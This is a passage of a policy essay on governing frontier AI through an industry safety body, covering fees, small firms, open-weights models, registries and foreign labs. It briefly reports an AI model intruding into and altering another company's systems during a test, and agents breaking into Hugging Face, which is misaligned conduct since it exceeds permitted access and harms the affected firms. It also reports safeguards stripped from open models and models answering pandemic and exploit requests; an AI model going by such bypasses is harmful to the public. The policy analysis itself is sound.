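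Under Thomas's charge on suppliers of computing power, no single developer could threaten to withhold the organization's funding. The law would also set a minimum and maximum rate, to prevent the industry from underfunding the organization and keep the organization from expanding without limit.

Revenue is a worse basis for fees than computing, because Alder, which has no revenue, would pay nothing even though its model needs as much testing as Google's. New York will charge large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of running its new AI office. The act doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to, but Alder's lack of revenue would exempt it in any case.

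Complying with the rules may cost a firm more than the fee. Suppose it takes five specialists at Thomas's rate, or $5 million a year. This is 0.3% of Alder's research budget but almost as much as Birch spent on computing for its model. Scaling the fee doesn't reduce this cost, because a small firm has to read the same rules and run the same tests as a large one.

Lighter duties for small companies would help. California ties both paperwork and risk assessment to revenue, but it would be better to let only the paperwork depend on a company's size. A small company could file one short report a year instead of four, use a standard safety framework instead of writing its own, and skip the committees. If its model is dangerous, though, it should go through the same tests as a large lab's model.

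Shared facilities could make those tests affordable. Few startups can hire biologists to check whether a model gives useful advice on making a virus, but they could pay for a few days of a shared team's time. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that labs fund common testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons, but it would keep industry money out of deciding what counts as safe. Anthropic suggests a common industry fund to pay outside evaluators, so that no evaluator depends on the lab it is examining. A startup could draw more from such a fund than it had paid in, and the large labs would still benefit if this prevented an accident that would have damaged them all.

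Small members also need votes. If every member in the example had one vote, the six startups could outvote the labs that paid nearly all the costs. If votes were proportional to fees, the startups would have less than 4% of the vote. Reserving some industry seats for each group would avoid both results, especially if independent members held the majority, as Thomas proposes. He wants the size threshold low enough to include startups that develop new models, partly so they have a say in the rules. He accepts that a transitional board might have to give each founding developer its own seat, but the law should require elections once membership passes a set number.

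A startup below the size threshold may still want to join. Hassabis expects Frontier Lab status to carry "significant prestige", and a hospital might eventually require it of its suppliers. An exempt startup would then lose sales to the companies the exemption was meant to help it compete with. The body could offer these startups voluntary testing at a low price, without the other duties.

### Who should set the line

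OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff to get through a complicated approval process. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that startups and open-source developers would find it much harder, and reports that critics fear safety rules will entrench the biggest companies.

The large labs could hurt startups by setting the size threshold low, which would make more startups pay for compliance, or high, which would keep startups from voting on rules they will have to follow when they grow. The labs could also leave the threshold alone and make the tests more expensive. For example, a requirement for 20 full-time safety staff would hardly affect Google but could put a company of 30 people out of business.

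So far, the large labs' published proposals mostly spare small firms. Anthropic's suggested revenue threshold has risen from about $100 million to $500 million, and Hassabis would exempt weaker models. This is some evidence against the worst suspicions about the labs, but these are opening offers to a sceptical Congress, and the benchmarks SAFA writes for itself would matter more.

There is little direct evidence of what AI safety rules cost a small company. California's law is only a year old, New York's isn't yet in force, and neither Thomas nor Hassabis gives an estimate. FINRA's loss of small members suggests that rules can burden small firms, but FINRA doesn't say how much regulation contributed to it. Reactor startups similarly complain that INPO's methods suit much larger plants.

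Thomas argues that taking part costs a trivial amount compared with training a frontier model. This is roughly right at his own threshold, where the $5 million for five specialists is less than 4% of the cost of a $140 million training run. But it is 36% of the $14 million that a run of 10^25 operations costs. A body that wants to start at this lower threshold therefore has to keep its basic duties very cheap and save the expensive ones for firms whose models turn out to be dangerous.

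Thomas answers the charge of self-interest by having the government supervisor set the threshold, with the industry body giving only expert advice. This also lowers the legal risk, because competitors who agree to impose costs on their rivals could face an antitrust suit. SAFA's current plan, however, doesn't include a supervisor. Until there is one, SAFA could at least let a committee with no members from the founding companies set the threshold.

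A supervisor would still need technical help, and much of the expertise is in the labs. OpenAI's proposal, for example, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop the missing measures with the companies it would be measuring. Large companies can also lobby a supervisor, just as Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang called the White House. The supervisor should therefore have to publish each proposed change to the size threshold, estimate how many firms it would newly cover or exempt, and take comments from startups before deciding.

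## Developers of open-weights models

Suppose Birch, the invented 15-person company whose model is good at hacking, joins a safety body and then publishes the model's weights. A month later the body decides that the model is too dangerous. It can fine or expel Birch, but neither penalty would stop people from using the model, because thousands already have the files, which will keep working even if Birch goes bankrupt. Expulsion is more effective against a broker because it stops the broker from trading.

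### Why release cannot be undone

A developer that keeps its weights private can withdraw a model overnight. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when export controls required a licence for any foreign person to access Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone with a copy could have kept using them.

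The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, fix safeguards that users have learned to bypass, decide who has access, or withdraw the model.

The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse this easily. Many users don't have to do it themselves, because Hugging Face, the online library of AI models, already holds thousands of versions with every safeguard deliberately removed, as Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), a researcher asks one such model how to make poliovirus and start a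 pandemic, and it answers. That doesn't prove the instructions would work, but the developer of a closed model could have noticed the question.

Some dangerous requests succeed even with a model's safeguards still in place. CAISI, the US government's testing office, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weights model that the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused on ten tasks that involved building attacks on known software flaws.

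Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes weakened its safety training, and standard tests often missed the change. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering, or to erase dangerous knowledge from a model before release. Özcan and colleagues consider these methods promising but immature, so a safety body can't yet rely on them.

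### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models are roughly four to ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. AISI found that on short hacking tasks GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3. On its general capability index, Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months between January and May.

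These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests probably measure the gap more accurately.

Open models can be dangerous even when they trail closed ones. AISI reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. If open models are four to ten months behind, they would reach that level between August 2026 and February 2027, although AISI warns that its results don't predict whether they will repeat those jumps. Open models can already do damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser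 into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

The lag between closed and open models gives a safety body some warning. When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, the body can expect an open model to have it within a year, so it can press software companies and hospitals to prepare. It can also decide what to do about the open model before anyone publishes it.

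### Who can be bound along the chain

An open model goes through several intermediaries between its developer and its users. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints, and the same is true of safety rules.

| Who | Proposed rule | Who would enforce it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Pass the same tests as a closed model | A standards body or government agency | Developers beyond its reach, and later changes to the model |
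| Site that hosts the files | Don't offer models that failed | Government | Existing copies and foreign sites |
| Cloud that runs the model | Don't provide access to banned models | Government | Privately owned computers and foreign clouds |
| Deployer | Use only cleared models and don't weaken them | A government supervisor | Individuals and criminals |
| Person who alters the model | Obey the licence and the criminal law | The developer or the police | Anyone they can't identify |

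Only the developer can stop a model from getting out. Tests of an open model should assume that its safeguards are gone, and if the model would be dangerous without them, the developer shouldn't publish it. This answers the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because bad actors will strip out its safeguards better than MacCarthy's reply does. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. That reply is weak because the developer of a closed model can close the user's account.

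A safety body could require every developer of an open-weights model to train a version to be as harmful as possible before release, to see what a malicious user could achieve. OpenAI has shown that this is practical. It delayed its first open-weights language model in six years in July 2025, citing safety, and ran this test for biology and hacking before releasing the model that August. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 didn't include such a test. CAISI tested the model only through prompts and describes its results on safeguards as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

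The hosting site is the next place to intervene. MacCarthy argues that most people would need a platform such as Hugging Face, or a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, to use a banned model, and that US law can reach all of these companies. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy answers that a ban would still drive the model underground, where ordinary companies wouldn't want it.

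A ban would probably deter careless users but not a determined criminal group, which needs only one copy. A site would therefore do more good by checking a very capable model before posting it than by deleting it afterwards. It couldn't check every model, because there are too many (Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025), but most were presumably far too weak to matter.

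Cloud providers matter because the largest open models need expensive chips. CAISI, for instance, ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips. But their control weakens over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems within a year or less. A provider that only rents out chips may not know which model a customer is running. To find out, it would have to inspect the customer's work, and many businesses choose open models to keep their data private.

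The person who alters a model is the hardest to bind. Licences can forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military projects despite a ban in the licence. The EU's rule on modified models applies only to companies that use a lot of computing power, and removing safeguards takes very little. That mostly leaves criminal law, which usually applies after someone has done harm.

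### Thomas's registry of cleared models

Thomas's proposed self-regulatory organization would bind frontier developers, but for open models he puts the main duty on deployers. He mainly has foreign models in mind, because their developers have little reason to cooperate. An American developer above his compute threshold would have to belong to the organization whether or not it published its weights.

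The government supervisor would keep a registry of open-weights models that had passed its tests. It would test each model at public expense, so that businesses wouldn't each have to repeat the work. If a model failed, someone could propose a fix and pay for a second test. Companies in the US could deploy only registered models. Each company would have to attest, under penalty, that it hadn't fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

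Suppose a hospital wants to use an open model to summarise patients' notes on its own servers. If the model is on the registry, the hospital signs the statement and can use it. If the model failed its test, a software company that hopes to sell it to hospitals could add protections and pay for a retest. The hospital would answer to the supervisor and would have no part in running the industry body.

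The registry's main advantage is that it needs no cooperation from the developer. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it from Hugging Face and completed a 21-page report within weeks of the model's release. Computing can also be cheap. AISI estimated that one run of a long simulated cyberattack with GLM-5.2 cost $46. Skilled staff would cost far more, but the public would pay for each test only once.

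However, a registry that tests published models acts after people can already download them. Hospitals and banks would stop using a model that failed, but someone who wanted to misuse it could still run it on a laptop. Thomas accepts that his rules would cover businesses better than individuals, but argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. His argument is plausible for accidents, such as an agent deleting a company's records, but less convincing for biological weapons, where the main worry is a few people who would never sign an attestation.

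The attestation has two gaps. First, a hospital that fine-tuned a model on medical notes might unknowingly weaken the model's safeguards and sign in good faith. The supervisor should therefore offer a short test for fine-tuned models and penalize only deployers that skipped it or lied. Second, a deployer could leave the weights alone but connect the model to tools that make it dangerous, such as software for scanning other companies' networks. The attestation should therefore cover the whole system the deployer runs.

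The registry also needs a lower limit. Read literally, Thomas's rule would prevent a shop from using a tiny translation model until the supervisor had tested it. It would be better to require registration only for models near a known danger level and altered versions of them.

Thomas's plan deals with free riders through its charge on providers of computing power, because the charge would reach everyone who rents chips to run a model. If the rate were 0.5%, a bank that spent $2 million a year on cloud computing to run an open model would contribute $10,000 a year, even if the model's developer had no involvement with the body.

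The charge wouldn't bind anyone to a safety rule, though, and it would miss models run on foreign clouds. It could also miss privately owned computers unless the law covered chip sales. Legislators would have to distinguish AI from other computing, or an animation studio could end up paying for AI tests. The bank would also be funding a body in which it had no vote, which is easier to justify if some of the money supports work that deployers can use, such as the short tests for fine-tuned models.

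### Testing before release and tiered access

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body whose tests would apply to any frontier-class model, open or closed. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he said the matter was urgent because within 18 months, open models that no government controls could have today's hacking abilities and pose much graver biological and nuclear threats. He added that future closed models would be dangerous too.

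Equal treatment is fair and easy to explain, but the moving threshold in Hassabis's plan is a particular problem for open models. Those that trail the best closed models by several months could always fall just below the threshold and never be tested. A law that required models to pass the test before US deployment would also have to count publishing weights as deployment. Otherwise, a developer could publish the weights and let others deploy the model.

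The EU's AI Act exempts open models, except the most capable ones, from some of its rules. Under Article 53(2), the developer of a general-purpose model needn't write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, so one that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

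A model with systemic risk loses the exemption. Its developer must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, like the developer of a closed model. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor, and encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release and clear warnings to users.

The exemption is a sensible way to spare small projects, because most open models can't do much harm. But Birch's model used too little computing power to be presumed risky, so it would keep the exemption unless the Commission designated it as such. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but that power is much weaker over files people have already copied than over a closed model.

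Özcan and colleagues would replace the choice between open and closed models with tiers of access. Most models could stay open to everyone. For a model above a set danger level, the developer could offer downloads only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Others could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. The developer could widen access as evidence of safety accumulated.

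Identity checks would destroy the core of open access and hold back American innovation, according to a Just Security article opposing blanket export controls on open models. A student in Lagos, for example, might fail a check that a large American company would pass easily. Verified access also fails if one approved user leaks the files. It therefore makes sense only for a few models, and the developer should assume that a leak will eventually happen.

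### The case for open weights

The main argument for open weights is that they give users more control over the technology. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, its customers had no say. A company with its own copy of an open model doesn't face this risk. AISI worries about misuse, but it also says that open models are dependable, because no provider can change or retire them, and that they let users keep their data private. A letter that Microsoft (2026) published calls for giving Americans more control over the technology they rely on.

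Open models also compete with closed ones. On hacking tasks that both Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro solved every time, AISI found that the average cost per task was $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ran the body that decided whether a model like DeepSeek's was safe, they would be judging a product that can do some of the same work for less than a fortieth of the price. Even if they judged honestly, few of their competitors would believe that they had.

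Open models also have the benefit of public scrutiny, because researchers can examine them without the developer's permission. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

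These arguments have wide support in the industry. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* lists Meta, Mistral and the startup Reflection among the signatories of a letter in July. Lawfare counts more than 230 organisations, besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, behind an industry letter that warns against broad restrictions. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips they run on. But the closed labs have a commercial interest in restrictions, so the signatories' interests don't settle the matter.

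The argument that outside scrutiny makes open models safer is weaker than it sounds. Özcan and colleagues point out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can't see exactly how the developer made the model. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw also can't repair the copies already in use. Users of ordinary open-source software install the corrected version because they want to be safe, but someone who wants to misuse a model will keep the flawed one.

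Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that Delangue's claim about defence was overstated. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. He thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all.

Competition is a good reason to leave most open models alone, but it doesn't justify exempting the few that could cause a disaster. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes ineffective export controls and supports a healthy mix of open and closed models, but it also gives the firms that provide access to models a role in dealing with misuse. A registry of the most capable models would be compatible with this position.

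The worry about a few labs controlling access is the hardest to answer, because it would be justified if those labs ran the tests. A government supervisor should therefore set the danger level, publish its reasons for rejecting a model and hear appeals. It should also prefer a delay to a ban where a delay would be enough. The developer of a model that is good at hacking could first offer it through the developer's own service, and publish the weights six months later, once software companies had used the model to find and fix flaws in their products. This wouldn't work for a model that can help design a virus, since nobody can protect the world's population against new viruses in six months.

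### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Supporters of open models have also formed their own organisation, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which launched on 27 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the alliance's aim as an "open defense stack for agents". According to Evertiq's *Nvidia leder ny global säkerhetsallians för AI* (2026), its founders included Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Adobe, Siemens and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software.

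By 4 August the Alliance had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). In its first week it had recruited 20 times as many members as the Frontier Model Forum had in three years. The members included large users of AI, such as Visa, BlackRock and Capital One, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the three companies behind SAFA.

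It could do so partly because it asks little of its members. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites members to contribute tools, models or research, work on shared standards and help shape advice to governments. Microsoft, for instance, has contributed software for finding weaknesses in AI systems. The page doesn't mention inspections or penalties.

The Alliance's first proposed guidelines, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), deal with security incidents. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation published them for comment in August. An organisation could confidentially report an incident, an agent's misbehaviour or a near miss. The Alliance would analyse the report, warn anyone affected and look for failures that recurred among its members. It would then recommend improvements based on the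 evidence.

This resembles WANO's early work and could be valuable, because a bank that runs an open model is likely to notice problems that the model's developer never hears about. The Frontier Model Forum's information sharing can't cover these problems because the bank isn't a member. But SAFE wouldn't test a model before release or tell a developer not to publish it, so by the definition used for the Forum, the Alliance is only partly a safety body too.

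A second body solves the outsider problem only for the rules that both bodies have. If the Alliance and SAFA exchanged incident reports, Nvidia and Visa could share a warning system with SAFA's members without joining a body founded by three of the closed labs. Microsoft and Amazon could help connect the two bodies, since both companies belong to the Forum and contribute to the Alliance. But the Alliance has no rule on testing before release, so a developer that chooses it over SAFA avoids SAFA's main requirement.

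Having two safety bodies to choose from does little damage while both are voluntary, because a developer can join neither. The choice would become a serious problem if a law or a large customer accepted membership of either body as proof of safety. Developers with the riskiest models would then choose the more lenient body, as brokers could when they had a choice between the NASD and direct regulation by the SEC.

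The US government has already created a choice of this kind. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced models covered only closed ones. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, notes that excluding open models could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, and that the excluded models included the Chinese ones that worried Washington most.

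Meta's plans show how the exemption could work. MacCarthy reports that Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a security test and altered them. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version. Under the framework as reported, publishing the weights would have exempted that version from review, even though Meta could no longer withdraw it if something went wrong. Within days, the White House was preparing to include powerful open models in the review, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

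Two bodies could work if one supervisor approved both sets of rules and every model above the danger level took the same test. The Alliance could then write rules for deployers, which its members understand well, while SAFA covered training and internal use at the large labs. A developer could join whichever body it trusted more, but it couldn't avoid the test by switching bodies or by publishing its weights.

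## Foreign labs

The US can't make DeepSeek test a model before publishing it, because the lab is in China, where American regulators can't inspect its offices or collect a fine. The US can still keep the lab's untested models out of its own market, for example by restricting which models American banks may use. It can also help build an international body that DeepSeek would be willing to join.

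Most of the foreign labs near the frontier are Chinese. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. An agreement between the two countries would therefore cover most of the world's capacity for training frontier models.

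### Certifying foreign models for the US market

Google and Demis Hassabis want a US body's rules to cover foreign models, and Thomas explains how this could work. For closed models, the law would forbid cloud companies, deployers and resellers (firms that sell access to other companies' models) from offering a foreign model until the self-regulatory organization had certified it. Open-weights models would go through the government's registry instead.

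If a Chinese lab wanted to sell a closed model to American insurers through Amazon's cloud, the organization would test the version Amazon planned to offer. Amazon could start selling the model once that version passed, but would be breaking the law if it started earlier, whatever the lab had done. Securities law uses the same technique when it makes an American broker responsible for a foreign broker's trades.

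The certificate would apply only to the version sold in the US. If the model runs on Amazon's servers, Amazon can ensure that customers get that version. But if a reseller forwards requests to servers in China, the lab could replace the model the day after the test, and the reseller might never notice. The law should therefore require a certified model to run in the US or in another country whose inspectors the US trusts. A lab worried about the security of its weights might refuse, and would then lose its American customers.

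Thomas's plan would require foreign firms to follow the rules but give them no votes or board seats. Foreign nationals can't get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests, and Thomas thinks Congress would never let a Chinese firm vote on rules for the US market. He adds that foreign companies already list their shares on American stock exchanges under rules they had no part in writing.

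This argument is convincing for Chinese labs but less so for Cohere and Mistral, which come from allied countries. A security clearance matters for running a test on biological weapons, but not for voting on fees or filing deadlines. Cohere would have to obey rules that three of its competitors had helped write. Letting foreign firms comment on draft rules and appeal to the government supervisor would partly answer this objection without giving them access to classified work.

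The EU already applies its rules to foreign labs, most of them American. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a company outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it offers a general-purpose model there. The representative checks that the lab has written the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers officials' questions. A representative that has reason to think the lab is breaking the Act must resign and tell the Commission why. Developers of open models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

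A representative gives officials someone to question, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay a fine. A lab could hire a small law firm in Dublin as its representative and keep all its money in Hangzhou. An American version of the rule could require the lab to deposit, say, $20 million before its first sale and forfeit the money if it lied about its tests.

### What certification misses

A regulator may have little leverage over a lab that doesn't need its market, as Italy found with DeepSeek. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked how DeepSeek handled users' data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The order could restrict DeepSeek's own service, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights of its latest model.

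Individuals can often get round a block on a closed model too, so certification, like the registry of open models, works better on businesses.

Use in other countries is a larger gap, because a criminal group abroad could use an uncertified model to attack an American hospital. Suppose a Chinese lab's model has a 2% yearly chance of causing a serious accident, and a tenth of its use, and of that risk, is in the US. If certification removed nine tenths of the risk from American use, the total would fall only to 1.82%. American patients would be safer from errors in their own hospital's software, but hardly any safer from attackers abroad.

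As with federal purchasing, the threat of exclusion is only as strong as the profit a lab would lose. DeepSeek would lose little on the models it gives away, because American companies can run them without paying it.

A lab must also believe that passing the test will get it into the market. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two leaders discussed AI in November while Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies. If a Chinese lab expects the US to exclude its model whatever the test results, it has no reason to make the model safer for American testers. A certification law should therefore promise that private companies may buy any model that passes.

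### Reciprocity

Other countries could copy the American rule, and a lab would then face a separate test in each one. If 20 countries each took 30 days to test a model, one after another, the lab would wait 600 days. Testing in all of them at the same time would be faster, but the lab would have to show an unreleased model to 20 governments.

Google would avoid this through international agreements. A model that passed the American body's checks would automatically count as verified in partner countries, which Google hopes would let that body set the global benchmark. Thomas describes a more equal arrangement, in which each partner country would accept the others' approvals. He regards this as the lasting solution and certification as a near-term measure.

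Partner governments would probably insist on reciprocity. If France accepted American approvals of OpenAI's models, it would want the US to accept French approvals of Mistral's. Each lab's home country would always do the testing, so a lab could not shop around for the most lenient tester. However, a government might go easy on its national champion.

Countries outside the US long relied heavily on American safety approvals for Boeing's aircraft. Then two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. China grounded the plane before the US did, and European regulators carried out their own review before they let it fly again. A country that accepts foreign approvals of AI models would similarly need the right to see the test results and to stop accepting the approvals.

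The US and China face an additional difficulty because their tests measure different things. Since 2023, China has required many AI services for the public to pass a security assessment, much of which concerns banned content, including political speech. Passing it is little evidence that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon. Reciprocity between the two countries would have to start with a short list of dangers that both governments fear and leave everything else to national rules.

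### Altman's forum and China's organisation

Sam Altman's plan uses access to American AI as the incentive to comply. He suggested an international forum to G7 leaders in June 2026 and set it out in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the US-led forum would set standards, analyse models' risks and provide the technology to countries and companies that followed the rules. Axios adds that access to markets would be part of the leverage.

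Altman compares the forum to the International Atomic Energy Agency, among other bodies. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, likened it to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. A forum on that model would be weaker, because the Board's standards bind nobody until national regulators adopt them.

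Access is a good incentive for a country with no frontier lab, but a poor one for China, which has strong models of its own. Any other country that Altman's forum shut out could run those Chinese models, so exclusion would leave it several months behind.

The US has also made the offer less attractive. Five days before the lunch, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. Capacity reports that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, was glad American officials recognised the danger but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". A government that accepts the forum's rules in return for access will want some assurance that the US can't suddenly end that access.

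It is unclear whether China could join. OpenAI's Chris Lehane described a forum for "different democratic countries", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), while Altman pointed out in his article that rival powers have governed dangerous technologies together before. An article from the Washington think tank Brookings urged the G7 to accept the labs' offer only if the standards were enforceable. But a forum that punishes countries by excluding them cannot use that threat against a country it never invited. OpenAI has also promised to push for "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities and managing risk, which sounds closer to reciprocity than exclusion.

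China has set up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Caixin Global (2026) notes that WAICO operates outside the UN system.

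Any willing government can join WAICO, according to a Chinese official quoted in Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, and its first task would be to draft technical and ethical guidelines. This makes it more open than Altman's forum, but its members are governments, and China is the only founder with labs near the frontier. China could order DeepSeek to follow WAICO's guidelines, but it could do the same without WAICO. The organisation may matter more to members such as Ethiopia and Indonesia, which want a say in standards that others would otherwise write for them.

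| Plan | Who takes part | Why a Chinese lab might comply | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's certification | Any lab whose model a US company wants to offer | Access to US customers | Use outside the US |
| Reciprocity | Governments that test their own labs | One test instead of many | Each government must trust the other's tests |
| Altman's forum | Governments, technical experts and others | Access to American models and markets | China has its own models and may not be invited |
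| WAICO | Governments | Orders from Beijing | No announced tests or penalties |

### What Chinese labs have promised

Chinese labs have already signed pledges much like those of Western labs. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, which required it to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Later that year, the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with such a policy, and Zhipu wasn't one of them. Neither was the French lab Mistral, so the failure wasn't unique to Chinese labs.

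The first 17 signatories joined the Chinese AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangerous behaviour before release, protect data and be more open about their work. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Chinese ones set no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back.

The evidence on compliance is thin. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave Zhipu and DeepSeek a D for safety and Alibaba a D-minus. Meta and xAI also got a D, and the best grade was a C-plus. The institute relied heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful lab that published little would have scored badly. CAISI's test of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is more direct evidence, and it found serious gaps in the model's safeguards.

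There are also signs of serious interest in safety. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published the kind of risk framework that Zhipu had promised. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 another government institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and testing resources.

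### Where the US-China dialogue stands

China and the US agreed to talk about AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session was held in September as part of trade negotiations. The US proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) notes that chip export controls were not part of the talks. By the end of Xi's visit to Washington on 25 September, both sides had agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

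Two months later, the channel still lacked important details. Nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Udinmwen reports that neither side had explained how this would work.

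*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This item is less prominent but may be more useful to a safety body, because reciprocity would depend on it. Neither government can accept the other's approvals without knowing how the other tests models.

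In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The balloon incident of February 2023 supports them. After the US shot down the Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries had a line for such calls. An AI channel that nobody had used for routine matters could fail in the same way.

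### Where labs differ from reactor operators

The US-China dialogue is between governments, whereas WANO brought together the companies that ran nuclear reactors on both sides of the Cold War. That makes WANO the obvious precedent for a body that includes both Anthropic and DeepSeek, but the reactor operators had several advantages that AI labs lack.

Nuclear operators are more exposed to one another's accidents, as the shutdowns across Japan after Fukushima showed. AI labs in the same country may be in a similar position. When export controls stopped Anthropic's models in June, OpenAI agreed to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had vetted. Axios reports that OpenAI hoped to avoid having its models stopped too.

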